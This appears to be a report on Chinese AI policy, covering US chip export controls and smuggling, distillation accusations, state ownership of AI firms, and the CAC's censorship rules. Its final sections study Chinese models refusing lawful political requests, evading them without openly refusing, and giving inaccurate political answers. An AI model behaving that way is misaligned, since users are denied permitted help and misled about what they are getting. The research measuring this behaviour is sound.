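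China's AI researchers are one of its strengths. China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents, and 89% fewer AI scholars were moving to the United States than in 2017, according to research described in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Counts of papers and patents are weak evidence of quality. The models are better evidence, since Chinese laboratories have helped to develop methods that the whole field now uses. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of a model for each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion at a time. DeepSeek popularised this design among open frontier models, though it did not invent it.

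### How the chip controls work, and where they leak

The American controls require a licence to send China any chip above set levels of performance, or the machines for making such chips. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can restrict processors made in Taiwan. The details have changed often. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules, and sold China almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the H20.

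Licensed sales can therefore undo much of what the controls achieve. In a warning about a possible policy, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's stronger H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smuggling is the second leak. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, adjusting for undetected cases, and made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. The two results overlap, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. In the largest case,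 US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Customs data also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad instead of importing them, which American rules generally allowed. Graylin concluded that Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely this way, using Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in foreign data centres. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more of those chips for a model much larger than K3.

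### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

To close this route, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to anyone, anywhere in the world, who exports or transfers advanced AI chips. They need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

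"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. That measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 scores about 16,000. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, so a Chinese company can still rent enough for experiments, but not enough to train its next flagship model. It can't get around the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, because the rule counts those together.

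The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's effect will be determined largely by enforcement, because the requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and smugglers have already hidden chips' real users behind chains of companies.

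The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute. Moonshot may yet find other chips. But if the forecast is right and American companies keep their pace, a model delayed by six months will be about six months further behind American models when it is released.

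### What distillation can and can't explain

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek has distilled its own model, R1, using its reasoning to improve models with as few as 1.5 billion weights. The weaker model learns ways of solving problems that its developer would otherwise have to discover through expensive trial and error. But it learns little about subjects the developer never asked about or the stronger model refused to answer questions about. The developer still has to build a capable base model first, and needs chips to train and run it.

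This year the accusations came from the White House as well as from American companies. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, saying it had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia chips covered by export controls. Beijing has called the distillation charge baseless.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's test results as support for the charge that it was trained on Claude's answers. K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. The results fit the charge but aren't strong evidence for it, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also far behind in hacking and nearly as far behind in abstract puzzles, which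 no safeguard blocks. A simpler explanation is that the developers of both models spent less effort on the models' weak areas.

The dates also limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable. Moonshot unveiled K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and it must have done most of the training of a model that size by the time Fable 5 was released. Fable's outputs could still have improved K3's post-training, and earlier Claude models could have contributed for longer.

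The most direct evidence that distillation matters is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion weights that the company had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Distillation probably explains some of how quickly Chinese laboratories catch up, but probably not most of what their models can do, since copying answers doesn't account for their efficient designs or large base models.

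### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of the export controls think they hold China back. They argue that China's chips are years behind because the controls deny it the tools to make better ones, and that Chinese laboratories lose time adapting their software to Huawei hardware. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten the controls and disrupt distillation, and argues that democracies could then have a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because it competes with the companies they would restrict.

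Critics reply that scarcity has taught Chinese engineers to do more with less and has given Huawei a captive market. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its new customers find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them. Washington can lift a control at any time, but China will still have a domestic chip industry. Graylin accepts part of each argument and judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

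The H20 episode weakens the critics' case somewhat. When Washington allowed sales of the chip again, Beijing restricted them, which suggests that China's leaders want self-sufficiency regardless of American policy. If so, relaxing the controls might give Chinese laboratories more compute without slowing Huawei much.

Several findings would help settle the argument. If scarcity produces efficiency, Chinese laboratories should need less compute than American ones to reach the same score without distillation, but nobody has shown this cleanly. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would favor the critics, as would Huawei beating Epoch's forecast of about 1% of Nvidia's output once the foreign memory is gone. A growing capability lag during 2027 would favor the supporters, although the tighter chip rule and the better safeguards against distillation arrived at nearly the same time.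 Comparing laboratories could help separate their effects. If compute is the cause, laboratories that rented most of their chips abroad should slow down more than those that trained at home.

Current evidence favours the supporters for the next two or three years. The memory stockpile is running out, the new rule targets the compute that frontier training relies on, and Moonshot itself expects a serious delay. The critics may be right about the 2030s, when Chinese lithography machines and far more Chinese memory could be available.

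### "AI Plus" and the factory floor

Beijing also aims to put AI to wide use, which depends less on having the best model. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", an initiative to use AI in industry, science, public services and government. Luong describes widespread adoption as the initiative's organising principle.

A country can trail in AI models and still lead in using AI in manufacturing. A system that spots bad welds doesn't need to solve olympiad mathematics, and a six-month lag in models matters little to a factory that takes three years to reorganise around AI. Price often matters more than the lag. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (pieces of text) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. A company can also download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own machines. Luong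 argues that the factories then produce data on physical work that American laboratories can't easily get, and that this data improves the next models. Chip controls barely affect this "physical loop", as Luong calls it.

China installs more industrial robots than any other country, but many industrial robots repeat a fixed program and need no AI model, so that figure measures automation more than AI. Robots meant to handle unfamiliar objects and places are newer and still at an early stage. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited in Shanghai in July, and participants expected many of them to fail or merge within a year or two. Unitree, one of the best known, made 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots and 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025. People still do about 80% of its assembly work by hand.

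Graylin thinks Washington underestimates China's lead in robot hardware and supply chains, but identifies the real constraint as software and training, which are most exposed to a shortage of compute. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, seems to agree. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports a speech in which Wang said robots could take off as chatbots did once the industry makes breakthroughs in software. If they are right, Luong's physical loop depends more on the chip controls than it appears to. China could fill its factories with cheap, adequate AI using the chips it has now, but robots that can do most of a factory worker's job may need the kind of compute it is struggling to get.

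## Who owns and directs China's AI companies?

Founders and private investors own most of China's leading AI companies, and much of the investment is foreign. The state holds small stakes in some of them, but even without shares it has a large say in where these companies incorporate, who may buy them and whether their engineers may travel.

### The shareholders

The figures below come from company filings and press reports, and several are approximate.

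| Company | Main owners | Known state holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, about 67%; outside investors, nearly all without votes | Just under 5% |
| Moonshot AI | Founder Yang Zhilin, venture funds, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | State-backed funds joining in 2026, size undisclosed |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Founders, staff, venture funds; public shareholders since January 2026 | Minority stakes held by several cities' funds |
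| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, Alibaba, venture funds; public shareholders since January 2026 | No large one |
| Alibaba | Shareholders worldwide; a partnership of executives nominates most directors | 1% of a subsidiary |
| ByteDance | Foreign investors about 60%, founders about 20%, staff about 20% | 1% of a subsidiary |
| Tencent | Prosus, a Dutch investment company, nearly a quarter; founder Ma Huateng about 8% | No large one |

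DeepSeek's ownership changed the most this year. Liang's hedge fund paid for everything until June, when the company raised about 51 billion yuan, including some 20 billion from Liang himself. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), partly because smuggled or otherwise scarce chips were so expensive. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300s rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors supplied 2% of the first round and 27% of the second. These investors include the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

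Those percentages are shares of the money raised, not of the company. Investors in the second round bought about 17.4% of DeepSeek, and the state's 27% share of that round gives it about 4.7% of the company (0.27 × 17.4%). The national AI investment fund's stake from the first round brings the total to just under 5%. Some of the private funds that invested may also hold state money, which would raise the figure slightly. Graylin and colleagues call DeepSeek "partially state-owned", which is accurate but could be misread as implying a larger stake.

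The 5% carries almost no votes. Nearly all outside investors put their money into partnerships that hold the DeepSeek shares, and a partnership's general partner makes its decisions. The general partner of the second-round partnership is a company 99% owned by Liang, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The national AI fund, the exception, holds its shares directly. Its stake is 0.39%, as 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) reported from the company register.

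DeepSeek also chose its investors. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that one state investor stayed out because its rules didn't allow it to invest through such a vehicle, and that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told the terms weren't negotiable. A company that the state was quietly taking over would probably not behave like this.

### Foreign money on its way out

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each have a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so foreigners buy shares in the Cayman parent, which has contracts with a Chinese firm that holds the licences. Chinese citizens formally own that firm. The contracts pass its profits to the parent, but Alibaba warns in its annual reports that the Chinese government could find such contracts illegal. Foreign shareholders therefore have a claim on the business but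 little control over it.

Moonshot started with the same arrangement and is now dismantling it. It told shareholders in May that it would begin, and had not finished by September, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市*. Moonshot plans to close the Cayman company, buy back the early investors' shares and have those investors put the money into the Chinese operating company, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026). It is also bringing in state-backed investors in the hope that regulators will approve a Hong Kong listing, 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*. The state's power over the listing thus led to the state shareholding in Moonshot.

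The rule against offshore parents has exceptions. In June, as Beijing seemed to be tightening it, regulators let the self-driving company Momenta list in Hong Kong with its offshore structure, according to Qi (2026), in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*. The US is also restricting foreign funding, and its Treasury tightened the limits on American investment in Chinese AI in October, according to Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*.

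State-linked investors supplied over 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). That market covers far more than AI, however. In DeepSeek's two funding rounds combined, the state supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies supplied 42%.

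### What the state owns outright

The state has its own AI developers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are government-backed non-profits, and China Telecom and China Mobile train models as well as renting out computing capacity. None of them has had a model near the top of the rankings in recent years. Z.ai falls between a state and a private developer. It came out of Tsinghua, a state university, and took money from funds in Beijing, Hangzhou and Zhuhai, but also from the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's oil company. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models but was not the only cause.

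### Golden shares and Party committees

A special management share, or "golden share", is a stake of about 1% that gives the state, for very little money, a board seat with a vote and early knowledge of the company's plans. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, which holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, an official who had worked on internet propaganda. A similar investor bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. Both subsidiaries handle content in China, so the stakes are better evidence about censorship than about who runs the parent companies.

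Party committees cost the state even less. Chinese company law obliges firms to provide "necessary conditions" for Party organisations, and Party rules call for a branch wherever there are at least three Party members. In a state-owned company, management takes major decisions to the Party committee before the board votes. A private company has no such duty, and its committee may do little more than organise study sessions, but it still gives the Party a channel into the firm that it can use when something goes wrong.

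In April 2018 China's broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app for vulgarity. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The order came from a regulator, though, and it's hard to find a case where a Party committee alone changed what a private AI company did.

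### Vouchers, contracts and state funds

Local governments help fund AI companies and compete to attract them. They offer startups office space, some computing capacity and meetings with city leaders, and Graylin heard that firms often value the meetings most. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. In return, the city's leaders hope for jobs, tax revenue and new products, all of which count when their superiors assess them. The whole scheme is worth less than 1% of DeepSeek's second funding round, so vouchers matter to small firms but hardly at all to frontier laboratories.

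Through procurement, the state gets working systems and some influence over suppliers that want further contracts. But government bodies don't always buy the models they use from the developer. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district put 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model to work on official paperwork. DeepSeek releases its weights for free, so a district can do this without paying the company.

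State investment funds gain more influence over companies that need something from the government besides money. DeepSeek took about a billion yuan from the national AI fund in each round and gave the fund a tiny stake. The fund gets a share of any profit and presumably learns more about the company than other investors do. Moonshot needs government permission to list its shares, so state investors probably have more influence over it.

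### Passports and takeovers

The state can also keep people and technology in the country. According to press reports from March 2025, DeepSeek's parent was holding the passports of some researchers, and officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The state spends nothing directly on such restrictions, which make it harder for foreign companies to hire away people who know how the models work. The restrictions burden the researchers, and may later hurt China if talented people avoid jobs that carry them.

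Reviews of foreign takeovers serve the same purpose. The Chinese founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, but Beijing blocked the purchase. Graylin reports that Tencent was said to be buying Manus for more than Meta had offered. If so, the founders were paid for the business but could not sell to the buyer they had chosen. Rules that took effect in June 2026 go further by letting officials review Chinese investments abroad, including arrangements to send technical experts or run training programmes there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

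Many democracies also review foreign takeovers. The Manus case is unusual because Beijing's command still applied to the deal after the company had moved abroad.

### Ant Group and the price of defiance

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said in a speech in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality. Senior officials were in the audience. Ma's finance company, Ant Group, was about to raise around $37 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

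The campaign then spread. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. In July the CAC acted against DiDi, and Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. In August Beijing limited children to three hours of online games a week. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books, so banks would have borne most of any losses. Alibaba's deals with merchants would have interested a competition authority anywhere. But the same regulators had approved Ant's share sale, and they stopped it ten days after the speech. Companies could reasonably conclude that a regulator may leave a problem alone for years and then act on it within days of a public challenge. The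 national social security fund's stake in Ant didn't protect the company.

The campaign was expensive for the state as well. Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value, and private investment in startups slumped. By February 2025 Xi was hosting Ma, Liang Wenfeng and other entrepreneurs at a televised meeting.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of making civilian research, industry and infrastructure useful to the armed forces and moving military technology into civilian use. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and has headed a Party commission on it since 2017. American officials often say it requires every Chinese company to hand its technology to the army. Many researchers who study it consider it less comprehensive than that, and describe it as an effort to open a closed market in which state defence conglomerates have long had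 the best connections.

Procurement records give some support to both accounts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, about three quarters had no reported state ownership, and most of these were young. The military does buy from private companies, but it has to advertise for bids and pay, which it wouldn't need to do if it could simply take what it wanted. The records leave out secret contracts, so they are weak evidence about the most sensitive work.

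The evidence on the frontier laboratories is thinner. Washington put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, which the company denied. That June, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and related bodies, and that the company had provided services to military research institutes. Reuters could not verify this. The procurement mentions are weaker evidence of military ties than they seem, because an army unit can download DeepSeek's model like anybody else and name it in a tender. The alleged services would matter much more, since the company itself would have provided them.

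### Arms of the state, or firms under pressure?

Those who see these companies as arms of the state can point out that none has successfully defied the top leadership in public. The law also requires them to help with intelligence work and to register their models before launch, and there is no independent court to back them if they refuse. On this view ownership hardly matters, because a founder with 67% of the votes would obey, and so would one with 5%.

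But the state is often divided over its aims. Graylin reports that central and local governments both seek shares in startups, and that firms with plans abroad often resist because a state shareholder puts off foreign customers and governments. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against American designations that they consider unjustified. Companies and investors can also make Beijing back down. In December 2023 the press regulator published draft limits on spending in online games, and the shares of Tencent and its rival NetEase fell so sharply that the government removed the official in charge and withdrew the draft within weeks. China's leaders want the country to lead the world in AI, and private companies make its best models.

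China's AI companies behave like ordinary firms under pressure in most of their daily work, including how they design models, set prices and pick investors. They follow the top leadership's direction on the rare occasions when it cares about the outcome. The difference is hard to observe because firms try to guess those occasions in advance. For example, Moonshot is giving up its Cayman company before its listing, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of that is obedience and how much is good business.

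Limits on foreign access to China's best models may soon provide a clearer test of who directs the companies. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later in July, laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to stop releasing their model weights. They may not have known about the plan, ministries may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than it sounded. Foreign customers supply a growing share of these laboratories' revenue, so an order to turn them away would go directly against the companies' interests.

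## How does the Chinese government decide what AI models may say?

The Chinese government leaves most of the censoring of AI models to the companies that make them. It lists the kinds of content that a public service may not produce. Companies train and test their models against that list, and the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the models before launch and can inspect them afterwards. This process is far more routine than blocking a takeover or holding an engineer's passport, and it affects practically every company with a public chatbot. Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics much more often than American models do, especially when a user wants help organising people inside China. These refusals are easy to observe, but it is harder to tell how many the state required and how many the companies added out of caution.

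### The law and the standard

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies, including the CAC and the police ministry, issued jointly in 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies or universities that develop a model without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also prohibits discrimination and violations of privacy, which are common concerns in democracies too.

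The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, gives engineers the practical detail they need to filter for vaguely worded offences such as "harming the nation's image". It divides the banned content into 31 risks. Eight fall under socialist values and nine are types of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, personal rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is intended to support the filing process, so a company that wants to launch has a good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

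### From training data to launch

Before collecting data from a website or dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use that source. After collection, it must sample the data again, then filter it with keywords, human checks and models trained to classify content. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist values, and the company must update it every week.

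Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must be clean. A company could pass with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, so a model will probably still have been trained on some of what the state wants to keep from its users. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the Georgetown research centre's translation of a draft companion standard, notes that "safety" in training data includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

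Next, the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good and bad answers. The company only has to spot-check examples that teach ordinary skills, but a reviewer must approve every example that teaches safety. The company then tests the model using its own question banks, which it must update every month.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
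|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. A general model must answer some questions on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs" while avoiding all 31 risks, so in effect the standard rewards answers close to the official line as well as refusals. A specialised model, such as an accounting assistant, may leave these subjects out, but its developer must then add them to the questions the model refuses.

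*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors can use the techniques that make AI models safe, cites a 2024 report with much larger numbers. According to that report, the CAC wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse. About half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the standard, which gives only minimums and came out a year after the report.

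The company then applies to its local cyberspace office for a filing. The Interim Measures require one for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a category broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months by February, partly by guiding companies through the process individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

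By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That means 497 services were added in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Another 955 apps only had to register locally, as they run on a model with a filing. Foreign companies can also file, and Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The large total suggests that the government uses filing more to shape services than to keep them off the market, although the CAC counts only successful applications.

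### After launch

A company's duties continue after it releases a model to the public. It must screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter banned content and employ people to monitor the service. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword list, which updates when the phone goes online. If a company finds illegal content in its model's output, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties for breaking the rules range from a warning to suspension of the service, and in some cases the company can face criminal charges.

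From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the regulator's account of what companies changed. Baichuan, an AI startup, stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 got better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". These changes look more like corrections after an audit than punishments. CSET's translators doubt that the standard's stricter requirements are enforceable, because competition in Chinese AI is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

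The government has added rules for particular products. Since 1 September 2025 a national standard has set out how companies should label AI-generated content, with both visible labels and hidden ones that software can read. In May 2026 the government issued a policy on agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Rules on AI companions that imitate a human personality followed in July, and one such service completed a filing in September or October. China has discussed a general AI law for years, but in November 2026 the CAC still cited the Interim Measures as the basis for filing.

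### Where the limits enter a model

Political limits can enter a model through its training data, through fine-tuning or through filters on the running service. Screening the data has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat facts that were never in its data, but changing the data afterwards means expensive retraining. A fine-tuned model may still contain the facts but be trained not to state them. Filters are separate programs that block questions or answers, and the company can change them within hours without altering the model.

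Researchers can rule out the company's filters by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. Any refusals that remain must come from the weights. To find out whether missing training data or fine-tuning causes these refusals, they look for signs that the model contains information missing from its answers. DeepSeek's R1 is useful for this because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

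Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each. For 12 topics (1.9%), they got no reasoning, only a blank reply or the error message "Content Exists Risk", probably from a filter outside the model. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the answer contained none of them, so R1 had evidently recognised the subject before dropping it. This happened most often with the legal system, politics and history, and never with the environment, technology or the 20 uncensored topics used for comparison.

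Counting keywords is a rough method. It can flag a good paraphrase as censorship and miss an answer that repeats the question's words while giving only the official view. The results show that the model had the relevant information in those 72 cases. But the researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so they can't tell whether the words were missing because of the model's fine-tuning or a filter that altered its answers.

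### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They wrote the questions in June 2023, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai, refused 10% of the time. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

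DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics that people in China can look up freely, to see whether Chinese models were just more cautious or less able in general. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics, which suggests that political sensitivity explains much of the difference. But three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the study is better evidence about the early years of the rules than about today's frontier models.

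Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer AI models, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, make the same distinction. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising other people and some only for help expressing an opinion, and both kinds included requests supporting and opposing the government. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, making 216 prompts in all.

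| Share of English requests refused | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on running a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers replaced the city names with Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

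The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government and 41.7% of requests for opinions against it. A model that had only learned to protect the government from criticism would presumably refuse the critical opinions more often. The models seem to treat organising people as risky whatever the cause, much as Chinese censors do on social media. But they refuse criticism that involves no organising more often than the earlier research would predict.

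The study provides strong evidence that Chinese models are more restrictive about requests concerning China, but it doesn't show that they are more restrictive about politics in general. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political requests. The gap was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but with only eight models, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). It disappeared when they left out two of the more permissive American models.

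CAISI has tested what models assert as well as what they refuse. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The direction of the difference fits the other studies, but the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since four times as many could mean 4% of answers or 80%. The US Commerce Secretary also presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", so the ratio deserves more caution than CAISI's capability scores, which other testers have broadly confirmed.

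### Does the language of the question matter?

All the models in Pan and Xu's study refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Language therefore can't explain most of that gap.

In Liu and colleagues' study, Chinese models treated organising people as about equally sensitive in Chinese and English. Location mattered less in Chinese, where the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was roughly 20 points, compared with 62 in English. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only outright refusals will therefore overstate how open a Chinese model is with its domestic users.

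Asking American models questions in Chinese also changes their answers, probably because of the text they learned from. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public training dataset for passages that matched Chinese state media (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other people had copied the material elsewhere, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of it.

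The researchers tested how such text affects a model by giving Llama 2, a small open-weight American model, extra training on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after training on scripted news it answered that China is not one and cited the "people's democracy".

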